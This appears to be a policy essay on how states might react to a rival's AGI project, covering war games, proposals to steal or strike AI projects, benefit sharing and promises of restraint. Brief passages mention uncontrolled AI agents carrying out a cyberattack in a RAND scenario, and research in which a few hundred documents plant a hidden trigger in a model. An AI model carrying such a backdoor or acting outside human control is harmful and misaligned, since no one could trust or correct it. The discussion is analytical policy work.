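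RAND runs a series of policy exercises called Infinite Potential. Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND picks 10 to 16 people for their careers, experience and knowledge. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players read intelligence reports, question an expert, discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. The situation then changes for a second turn. Rich Girven of RAND says it ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in the first year or so.

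*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support. The players first face the prospect that the United States will become a state outside the leading project, then learn that it may already be home to that project.

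Many players wanted to help American developers by investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress, while those who put safety first would give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. RAND's listed takeaways do not mention a missile strike or the theft of Chinese models, although countering China's progress could include sabotage.

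The players also wanted more information than the scenario provided. They could not tell whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic or whether the American company had really built AGI. They argued about what was holding AI companies back and how China could harm the United States if it got AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage, which RAND's game model takes as an input.

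Players who believed in such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is worrying because those procedures give someone a chance to notice that an alarm is false, and in the earlier example of spies looking for bids for dominance, only about a third of the alarms were correct.

All six groups faced the same scenario, so their advice probably differed largely because the players already held different beliefs about AGI. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that leaders' beliefs strongly affect the risk of preventive attack. But a player who already favoured confrontation might have stressed the first-mover advantage to justify it, so the exercise does not prove their view.

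Smith and colleagues report four runs of a second scenario, Robot Insurgency, which suggests how a mistake could start a conflict. A massive cyberattack hits the United States, and the government struggles to work out who is responsible. About a week later in the game, players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. Before they knew this, players who blamed China favoured responses incompatible with those of players who blamed terrorists or rogue AI. An accident in a hurried AI project could likewise look like sabotage by a rival, and the victim might retaliate against an innocent country.

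### Why players may not act as governments would

Girven says that the exercises are meant to help governments prepare, not to predict what they will do. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what they would choose, because a player who recommends confronting China doesn't risk the destruction of a city or defeat in an election. Players are also less likely to think of an option if RAND's designers have left it out of the staff papers.

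In the Two Moonshots scenario, intelligence agencies report that China is racing to AGI, so the players never have to work out whether an apparently ordinary Chinese investment programme is a bid for dominance. Real leaders might argue over this for months or dismiss the warning.

The players are also not typical of the people who would make the real decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another scenario, about an AI-generated virus, which had 119 participants across ten runs, drawn from senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. Such people have probably thought about AI more than most presidents have. Some of the centre's funding comes from donors known for supporting work on AI's dangers, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, but the centre's interests may still attract players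 who already take AGI seriously.

Six runs are also too few to reveal rare choices. Two Moonshots probably had between 60 and 96 players, but players in the same group influence one another, so the result is closer to six observations than to 80. If one group in ten would recommend a strike, there is about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of the six would.

In some exercises, a player represents China, but that player is not always human. In *Red Kraken*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran in July 2026, members of two House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent may imitate China's past hacking well, but none of those operations was a response to a foreign AGI.

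Other governments have begun to rehearse AI crises too. *AI National Security Scenarios* comes from a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In their scenario, criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The Dutch officials therefore did not have to decide whether to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines from a project that might come to dominate the Netherlands.

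### When the United States is the outsider

The United States leads in AI today, so most writing about outside states has China in mind. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper by Jacob Stokes, also considers what the United States should do if China gets AGI first. Stokes, who now works at CNAS, was a national security official in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will arrive, and describes his method as "informed speculation".

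Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, that country alone has it, and both have it. These phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, which would make a preventive attack even harder to time.

Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically let either country dominate the other. AGI could affect the balance of power through economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a loss of control over the AI, or its effects on politics. But a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power. The AGI would need to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. A state whose AGI could design a better missile, for example, would still need factories to build it.

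Two of his nine recommendations concern the possibility that China wins. One is to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The other is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Most of the rest are more conventional, such as opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, tracking the inputs to AGI, and cushioning AGI's effects on society.

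A government can doubt that AGI would bring dominance and still reasonably want plans to stop China from getting it, because preparing a plan takes few resources compared with an attack. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that China will get AGI first, and would put the chance of Chinese domination at 30% if that happened. In the running example, theft would be worth 6.1 to the United States once it was in that position. A plan that made the theft possible would therefore be worth up to about 0.6 in advance (10% of 6.1), before counting any alarm it caused in Beijing. A plan for a missile strike would be worth nothing with the chance of domination at 30%, because the United States would lose more by striking than it gained.

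Stokes argues that China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property would legally and morally justify stealing its AGI. He concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technological secrets. China could use the same argument to justify stealing from the United States after an American theft. The argument also suggests that a country's view of theft may depend partly on whether it is ahead, since American officials condemn Chinese companies for distilling American models while a former American official proposes stealing from China if China takes the lead.

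### What the headlines said

News outlets focused mostly on military strikes. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is broadly accurate, because Stokes does want the government to consider strikes, including preventive ones. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turns this into an instruction, although the article quotes Stokes calling physical attacks the option that "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

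The two articles also differ over sabotage. Wilkins writes that the United States, as a "laggard state", could try it. TechRadar quotes the same passage as Stokes's recommendation to the country. The passage refers to "the leading state's AGI systems", which fits a general account of a laggard's options better than advice to attack China. Both articles say that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, although he only assumes it for his analysis.

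The report also does not represent the views of the American government, or even of CNAS as a whole. CNAS (2025) says it takes no institutional positions and its publications reflect only their authors' views. A CNAS commentary published in The Dispatch (2025) described the debate over AGI as ranging from a new Manhattan Project to military pre-emption, and urged humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

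### How Chinese media replied

The Global Times, a newspaper that the Chinese Communist Party controls, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It wrote that China would not let "this fantasy" succeed, but did not say how China would respond to an attack, and it called for open international cooperation on AI. The newspaper was especially concerned that, through CNAS's connections, some of the report's ideas "could later pass through the revolving door into official policy". Kurt Campbell coordinated White House policy on the Indo-Pacific after helping to found the think tank.

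The editorial was less fair to Stokes himself. It quoted his remark that policymakers should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had set out to influence policy. Stokes was comparing AGI to nuclear weapons, which policymakers had to understand before deciding what to do about them.

*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, uses its headline to call a US think tank's proposal to strike Chinese data centres "reckless in the extreme". The phrase closely matches the words of an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, who said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike the centres because of how China might one day use them. Guancha warned that using a hypothetical technology to justify attacks on Chinese infrastructure would turn a technological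 contest into a shooting war.

A party newspaper may exaggerate its anger to rouse readers at home and deter readers in Washington. Still, the reaction suggests that planning in public has a drawback. Chinese officials who read that Americans want to rehearse an intervention have a new reason to hide and protect their AI projects, which would make any later inspection harder.

Other Chinese voices are calmer. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that high-level talks between the two countries should cover AI safety because some of the gravest risks cross borders. It also says China has repeatedly shown itself open to such dialogue. In line with this, the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, as CNAS notes.

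### Whether Beijing treats AGI as a race

Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal is not to achieve AGI but to use AI to improve many industries and services. Garrison Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) makes a similar argument from China's 2017 national AI plan. The plan aims for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely puts at about $190 billion today. That is less than a quarter of the $827 billion that a commercial forecast he cites expects the world market to reach that year. A government that expected to build a technology that could let it dominate the world would presumably have aimed higher. But the plan was written long before ChatGPT.

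Some American analysts disagree. Greg Levesque, for example, told a news site at George Washington University that China's leaders "view this as an existential race". The article describes a report that counts more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. It also describes a sharp increase in China's recruitment of AI scientists from the United States. This evidence shows that China takes AI very seriously, but it doesn't establish that its leaders see an existential race, because a government that only wanted better factories and hospitals would also need computing power and scientists.

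Speeches are just as hard to interpret. In one speech, Xi Jinping presented China as the leader of a new global AI order. Shortly before its exercise, CSIS interpreted this speech as a declaration that China meant to dominate the United States in the AI race. Xi may have meant that, but a country can try to lead in writing international rules, or sell its AI around the world, without racing to build AGI.

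Stokes' account fits the mixed evidence best. He considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy, still-developing combination of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. Companies' aims can also differ from the government's. DeepSeek openly says it wants to build AGI, and the state could adopt that goal if the company came close.

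China's attitude to stealing American AI is also mixed, according to Lohn's (2026) testimony to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. China has taken steps to acquire American expertise, hardware and models, but it has also banned American models and restricted purchases of American chips. Lohn thinks Chinese officials have probably seen research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and have probably noticed leaked Anthropic code designed to poison models copied from Claude. A government that suspected such traps would have less to gain from theft, because it could not safely use a stolen model for weapons or intelligence work.

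### Whether any government has adopted such a policy

The same commission gave Beijing a reason to think that the United States was racing. Its 2024 annual report chiefly recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. The commission can only advise, but a Chinese planner who read its report could easily have concluded about the United States what Levesque concludes about China.

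The United States has also acted to slow China down. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traced the controls to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and later became president of RAND. Concern about AGI spread among senior officials only after ChatGPT appeared, so the first controls are weak evidence that Washington already feared a Chinese AGI. But they show that a leading state may try to hold back its rivals long before anyone is close to building AGI.

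No government appears to have publicly announced a policy of stealing from, sabotaging or bombing a foreign AGI project to avoid being dominated by it. Even the Global Times only warns that Stokes' ideas might become American policy later. Stokes has called on the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, which suggests that he knows of no finished plan.

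Governments may still have secret plans, especially for espionage and covert sabotage, which they rarely announce. But MAIM depends on deterrence, and a plan cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Until governments explain their red lines to each other, at least in private, a leading project can only guess what they are.

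## Sharing the benefits of AI with outside states

A leading project can give rival states something to lose even if it doesn't know their red lines. In the international AGI project that William MacAskill sketches for Forethought, countries outside the project would also benefit, especially those that could steal its model weights or stay competitive by cutting corners on safety. They would risk losing those benefits if they turned to theft, espionage, racing or brinkmanship. MacAskill adds that sharing would also be fairer and improve people's lives.

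In the running example, the outsider loses 2 by stealing but gains 8.1 on average, because theft makes domination less likely. Suppose the outsider also receives a benefit worth 10, which it loses if the leader detects a theft. With a 60% chance of detection, the expected loss from stealing rises by 6, from 2 to 8. That is still slightly less than 8.1, so a government that only compared expected gains and losses would steal anyway. A benefit of 10.2 would be just enough to deter it.

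The necessary benefit depends on how likely domination seems and how often the leader catches thieves:

| Chance of domination | Benefit needed if 30% of thefts are detected | If 60% are detected | If 90% are detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 20.3 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.60 | 47.3 | 23.7 | 15.8 |
| 0.95 | 78.8 | 39.4 | 26.3 |

A small benefit is enough to deter an outside state that mildly suspects it will be dominated. A state that is nearly sure of domination would need a benefit worth a large part of its whole future, which it values at 100 if nobody dominates. The leader can offer considerably less if it gets better at catching thieves. Deterring commercial theft takes a larger benefit. If the thief also expects a profit of 3, the benefit has to be 15.2 at the 0.30 level of suspicion with 60% detection.

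Sharing can also help when the leader does not threaten to stop it. If sharing made the outsider 10 better off under a dominant leader, whatever the outsider did, a dominated future would be worth 20 to it instead of 10, and its gain from theft would fall from 8.1 to 7.2. This does less to prevent theft than a benefit the thief could lose, but in most of the formal models it would also reduce safety shortcuts. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), includes less dangerous racing among the reasons to share. According to GovAI's summary, sharing makes "losing" seem less bad.

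### What non-members would get

MacAskill calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. A non-member would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's permission, and had not attacked member countries. It would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, some of the profits, and "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". The project would also promise not to use AI to violate the non-member's sovereignty. Members would get all this, plus influence over decisions, returns on their investment and the right to buy frontier chips.

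The plan sets aside 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. On current populations, China would receive about 1% and the United States 52%. If the project made $10 trillion a year in profit, China's share would be about $100 billion, or half a percent of its present GDP. In return, China would have to give up frontier training. The money would matter most to countries that could never have used stolen weights. Malawi, for example, would receive about $4 billion, roughly a third of its GDP.

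Removing a country's good standing would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could not do it alone. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so a non-member accused of cheating would need some of the American allies to take its side.

### What Intelsat gave countries with few votes

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. The other members still received satellite service, a return on their capital, and free access to all inventions and technical data. They could own their ground stations, and their companies received contracts in proportion to investment if their bids were competitive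 on price and quality.

They also had some power, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. A new agreement capped the American share at 40% from 1973. Developing countries later gained from a rule against price discrimination. When competition forced Intelsat to charge rich countries less, it had to charge poor ones less too.

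Intelsat is good evidence that countries will accept a junior role in return for real benefits, but weaker evidence that rivals will. European governments considered threatening to build a competing system, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated the best terms they could. The Soviet Union launched its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. It remained small and did the United States little harm, because telephone satellites can't be used to conquer a country. A small, hurried AGI project outside the main one could be much more dangerous, and China, unlike Europe in the 1960s, already has the technology to attempt one.

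### Which benefits the leader could take back

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into resources for developing AI, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds. For preventing theft and attack, it also matters whether the leader can withdraw a benefit and whether the recipient can use it against the leader.

| Benefit | Can the leader withdraw it? | Does it strengthen a potential attacker? |
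|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments only | Somewhat, since it can pay for spies or chips |
| Cheap access to AI services | Yes, within minutes | Yes, if the models help with hacking or the recipient distils them |
| Medical and scientific results | No, once published, though the leader can stop supplying a drug | Usually little, but some biology could help make weapons |
| Equity | Only by freezing or seizing it, which would alarm other investors | Little, unless shareholders learn technical secrets |
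| Computing power | Yes if rented, no if the chips are in the recipient's country | Yes, because it can run stolen models and train new ones |

Access to AI services is the most obviously attractive benefit to share, because the leader can cut it off as soon as it catches a thief. But customers can also use that access to copy a model, as Chinese companies allegedly did when they distilled Claude. The leader could reduce this risk by offering older or more specialised models, slowing them down, or monitoring how customers use them, but each of these measures makes the offer less valuable. Chips delivered abroad are the worst choice for deterring theft, because the leader cannot take them back and a thief needs them to run a stolen model.

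Other proposals also tie access to good behaviour. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" whose members would get safe AI technology in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses certifying states that follow safety rules, which would then restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China joined such a scheme, other countries would have a strong reason to join too.

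A threat to withdraw access works only if the recipient cannot get something similar elsewhere. If China's own models could replace 8 of the 10 that American access is worth, China would lose only 2 if access were withdrawn. At a 60% chance of detection, the threat would then add 1.2 to the expected loss from theft instead of 6. A country without AI laboratories would lose much more, but it is also less able to steal and use a frontier model. Dennis and colleagues raise a related doubt, that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI widely anyway.

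### Shares in the leading company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Rival states could invest too, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. Foreigners would have a financial stake in the leader's success, but their governments would not get the board seat they could have in an international project.

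These shares could carry a small number of votes. Bostrom gives the example of three classes of share with equal claims on profits but 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 90% of the shares had one vote, 9% had ten and 1% had a thousand, a government that owned 20% of the company, all in one-vote shares, would get 20% of the profits and about 1.7% of the votes. Countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI might be allowed to buy shares with more votes.

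Bostrom expects ownership to reduce hostility partly because officials and business people in rival countries could personally invest in the AI company, and would then lose money if their government sabotaged it. He also thinks American property law would protect investors better than a treaty would. The Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, including foreigners' property, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. He notes that Roosevelt promised Churchill full postwar cooperation on atomic energy, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946, once the bomb had been built.

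Property law is least reliable in a national security crisis, when foreign shareholders would need it most. As Bostrom acknowledges, the American government can freeze foreign assets in such a crisis. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. The risk of losing access to those reserves had not deterred the invasion, although Russia's foreign minister later said that nobody had predicted the freeze. A Chinese government offered shares in an American AGI company would remember the freeze. Russia's experience also suggests that an AI leader who wants to deter other states by threatening to withdraw shared benefits should announce the threat clearly beforehand.

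Bostrom's model also favours people who can afford shares. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), to compare it with a project owned by the American government. The American project would score about 0.96 worldwide and global share ownership perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is better but still very unequal. MacAskill's 10% reserve would give poor countries a share without making them pay for it.

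### Whether benefits would be enough

A government that fears subjugation may not accept any benefit as compensation. Cheaper medicine for its citizens does little for a ruling party that expects to lose power. Bostrom concedes that shares are "certainly not enough" at present to make American rivals abandon their own AGI efforts. He claims only that shares might make those efforts smaller or less urgent, and might persuade a rival to stop if racing were clearly very dangerous for everyone.

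Fear also makes the offer less valuable, because the outsider might expect the leader to stop sharing once it dominated everyone. In that case, at a 0.3 chance of domination, a promised benefit of 10 is worth only 7, and the threat to withdraw it lowers the value of theft by about 4. At a 0.95 chance, the benefit is worth 0.5, and losing it would do almost nothing to deter even a missile strike, which would certainly end the sharing. Benefits therefore work best on governments that are not yet very frightened, and a leader would do better to start sharing years before AGI than during an intelligence explosion.

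Withdrawing a benefit can be dangerous too. An outsider that has lost it would again lose only 2 from another theft, and may take the withdrawal as the first step towards domination. In July 1941 the United States tried to restrain Japan by freezing its assets, which soon cut off most of its oil. Japan went to war in December, while it still had fuel. The leader could reduce this danger by withdrawing benefits in stages and saying how the outsider could win them back, but a smaller penalty for the first theft would deter it less.

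The leader might also punish the wrong country. If an outsider that doesn't steal still has a 20% chance of losing its benefit through a false accusation, stealing raises that chance by only 40 percentage points, to 60%. The threat then reduces the expected gain from theft by 4, not 6. It could be hard to judge whether a state is responsible, as in Linwei Ding's case, where the theft was clear but the Chinese state's involvement was not. The leader would have to decide in advance whether a whole country should lose its benefits because of what one of its start-ups did.

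Paying states not to steal or attack may encourage them to look threatening. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two nuclear reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then restarted its plutonium programme and tested a bomb in 2006. Critics can say that the agreement rewarded a threat, while defenders can say that it stopped plutonium production for eight years and that ending it made things worse. A fixed formula such as MacAskill's avoids part of the problem, because a country gets no more for building missiles or training hackers. But the leader would have to refuse to negotiate extra payments, which would be hardest with the most dangerous states.

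Finally, a country that comes to rely on the leader's AI gives the leader a new way to control it. If its hospitals and tax offices run on the leader's model, the leader can threaten to switch that model off. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones, and note that this is a drawback for people who want self-determination but may be an attraction for those who want influence. The problem is hard to avoid because the benefits that best deter theft are the ones whose loss would hurt most. A leader could reduce the problem by giving some benefits permanently, such as published research and training for local engineers, and by letting countries buy AI from more than one supplier.

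*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that the rivalry between the United States and China already strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. American politicians may therefore be least willing to offer anything to the countries most worth reassuring.

### Fairness as a separate reason

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped make it. They compare two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free after 1959, and the belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in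 the United States alone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base the claim on five arguments, about human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, the shared body of knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. No single argument is enough to justify the claim. The argument from human rights, for example, strongly supports sharing with people who lack food or medicine, but loses its force once their basic needs are met. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the arguments together justify the claim in most cases. They keep it separate from any right to a say in how the technology is governed.

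If outside states are owed a share of AI's benefits, the leading project should share even with countries that could never threaten it. This partly answers the worry that sharing rewards threats, because a country would not need to threaten anyone to receive its share.

But fairness and deterrence sometimes conflict. Under MacAskill's plan, a country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade, so its people might go without a new medicine because their government had stolen a model, even though their moral claim to the medicine would be as strong as before. The project could instead share essential medicines and basic scientific results with everyone, and make only profits and access to advanced AI depend on good behaviour. This would weaken the threat somewhat, but the penalty would fall more on governments than on patients.

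### Admitting a rival or paying it to stay outside

None of these benefits gives an outside state control over what it fears. The alternative is to let that state into the project. In its note on world government, Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. It doubts that the United States would accept a globally democratic project, and fears that such a project would be more likely to become authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project.

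Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition of democracies adds far more moral diversity than extending the coalition to everyone. The first change raises the number of people represented from one to 100 million, while the second raises it only about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to 8 billion.

These arguments are mostly about who would govern the world well, and are little help in predicting what an excluded government would do before the project finished. A survey of citizens is also weak evidence of how Beijing would vote on a project's board.

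Forethought's study of Intelsat acknowledges that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international project with China in the initial coalition. The project would promise early on that every other nation could join, partly because a worldwide ban on AI development outside it would need wide support to work. The paper accepts that fears of misuse might make participation more selective in practice.

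In the running example, suppose membership lowered a rival's estimate of the chance of domination from 0.3 to 0.1. The rival's gain from theft would fall from 8.1 to 2.7. Having staff inside the project might also make theft more effective. If stolen weights then had a 0.5 chance of preventing domination, instead of 0.3, the gain would be 4.5. That is still more than the original downside of 2, but well below the downside of 8 that applies when the member also has a benefit to lose. Admission and benefits together could therefore deter a theft that neither would deter alone.

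Offering a rival membership reassures it only if membership brings real influence. Under MacAskill's plan, China could join only as a non-founder. The United States and the other founders would together hold 67% of the equity, just over the two-thirds of votes that major decisions require. If they agreed, they could overrule China even if every other shareholder sided with it. Giving China such a seat would therefore carry little danger but also offer it little reassurance. In 1946 the United States offered the Soviet Union a place in a system of international control over atomic energy, with no veto over the punishment of violators, and the Soviet Union refused.

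China might value limited power over the project more than a larger payment. Forethought describes its plan as giving countries other than the United States meaningful influence over only a few decisions. The project could give an authoritarian rival similar influence, such as a veto over using AI to attack or disarm other states, without giving it a vote on research or access to the weights. The rival would still have to believe that the project would respect the veto after becoming dominant. The United States might refuse to accept any such limit, and the rival might use its veto to extract other concessions.

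Rendall and colleagues note that proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the obstacles that have long frustrated plans for international control of atomic energy. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail. They suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step, which would not require anyone to share votes or model weights.

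## Promises to respect sovereignty and what makes them believable

An outside state that receives money, medicine or even a seat on the project's board still has to wonder what will happen once the project is strong enough to ignore it. The leader can promise to leave other countries alone, but it makes that promise while they can still monitor it and retaliate, and it may have to keep the promise after they have lost the ability to do either. In 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders after Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

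### How much belief a promise needs

A promise can change an outsider's behaviour even if the outsider only half believes it. In the running example, the outsider values a dominated future at 10. Suppose the leader promises treatment that would raise this to 60, and the outsider thinks there is a probability q that the leader will keep its word. A dominated future is then worth 10 + 50q. The table shows what this does to the gain from theft when the chance of domination is 0.3, and to the gain from a strike when it is 0.95:

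| Belief in the promise (q) | Value of a dominated future | Gain from theft (cost 2) | Gain from strike (cost 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.1 | 42.8 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 7.2 | 38.0 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
| 1 | 60 | 3.6 | 19.0 |

Theft stays worthwhile in every row because the outsider loses so little by spying. A strike stops being worthwhile once the outsider thinks the leader is more than about 12% likely to keep its promise. That low threshold is encouraging, but it arises only because the strike was barely worthwhile to begin with. If the outsider expected to lose 20 from a strike instead of 40, the threshold would be about 96%.

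A weak promise can also add to the effect of shared benefits. The threat of losing a benefit worth 10 raised the expected loss from theft to 8, which was not quite enough to deter a gain of 8.1 but would deter a gain of 7.2.

### The fear of being trampled

The fullest study of how a leading state could make such a promise believable is *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell of GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Patell and Guest imagine that AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, and that other governments fear "trampling", meaning that the United States will use this advantage to end their countries' existence. Under a strategy of restraint, the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if it easily could, and would try to prove this in advance.

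Most of Patell and Guest's proposals concern the American government, although companies are building the AI. They argue that the government may buy the most dangerous capabilities or become more closely involved with the companies. Foreign governments may also assume a close connection where none exists. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as an extension of American state power.

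Two problems make restraint hard to prove. The power shift problem is that a country's behaviour today, when others can punish it, is poor evidence of how it would behave once they can't. A penalty that looks large today may also look small once the country is much richer. The type shift problem is that intentions change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same officials may become more ambitious once domination is within reach.

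Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very hard to make a believable promise if outsiders were sure that it was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to trample them. But real governments are likely to doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, and whether the United States would use it to trample them. If an outsider thought each of these had a 50% chance of being true, it would see a 12.5% chance of being trampled before hearing any promise. It might also expect the American advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise would only have to hold until others caught up.

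### Signals the leader can send now

A government can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the study of international relations and judge how well each would work:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that would cost it its reputation | Some value, but probably not enough alone |
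| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money to show good faith | Poorly suited to showing restraint |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying to maintain a foreign base | The same weakness as a sunk cost |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A deposit with a third party | Among the more promising, if the deposit is large enough |

Their model shows why spending money does little to prove a leader's restraint. Suppose dominating others is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 40 in a preventive war. The restrained leader would pay up to 40 to avoid the war. The aggressive leader would pay up to 140, because avoiding the war also lets it dominate others. So heavy spending on reassurance should not comfort an outsider, since an aggressive leader would spend at least as much as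 a restrained one.

A penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is at least 100, so that even the aggressive leader does better by keeping its word. The penalty does not reveal which kind of leader the outsider faces, because both kinds would make the same promise. Damage to the leader's reputation is unlikely to reach 100, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may no longer be able to punish a dominant country.

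A promise to respect sovereignty is even less believable if a restrained government might turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. An outsider that would lose 90 from being dominated and 40 from attacking should hold back only if the probability of that change is below 40/90, or about 0.44. If it would lose only 5 from attacking, the limit is about 0.06. This calculation assumes that an attack would certainly work and that the penalty for breaking the promise would be too small to restrain the newly aggressive government.

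Outsiders would have to check that the penalty for breaking a promise is real and that someone will still be able to impose it after the leader becomes dominant. Diplomacy cannot establish this by itself, because a leader can give private assurances it doesn't intend to keep. But Patell and Guest think regular talks can help outsiders deal with the risk that the leader's intentions change, since each meeting gives them newer evidence about the people in charge. The talks can also show the leader whether anyone believes its promises.

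### Limits on who may order an attack

The leader could change its own laws and institutions so that no small group could decide to violate another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty and writing public rules for how the government uses its AI. They would also give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes and more say over the use of force.

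Foreigners could easily read such laws but would find it harder to tell whether the government obeyed them. American presidents have ordered limited attacks without asking Congress first, and the Trump administration said it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to an attack by AI-controlled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within a day. Covert action is even harder to restrain, because a president can limit reports to eight members of Congress in "extraordinary circumstances".

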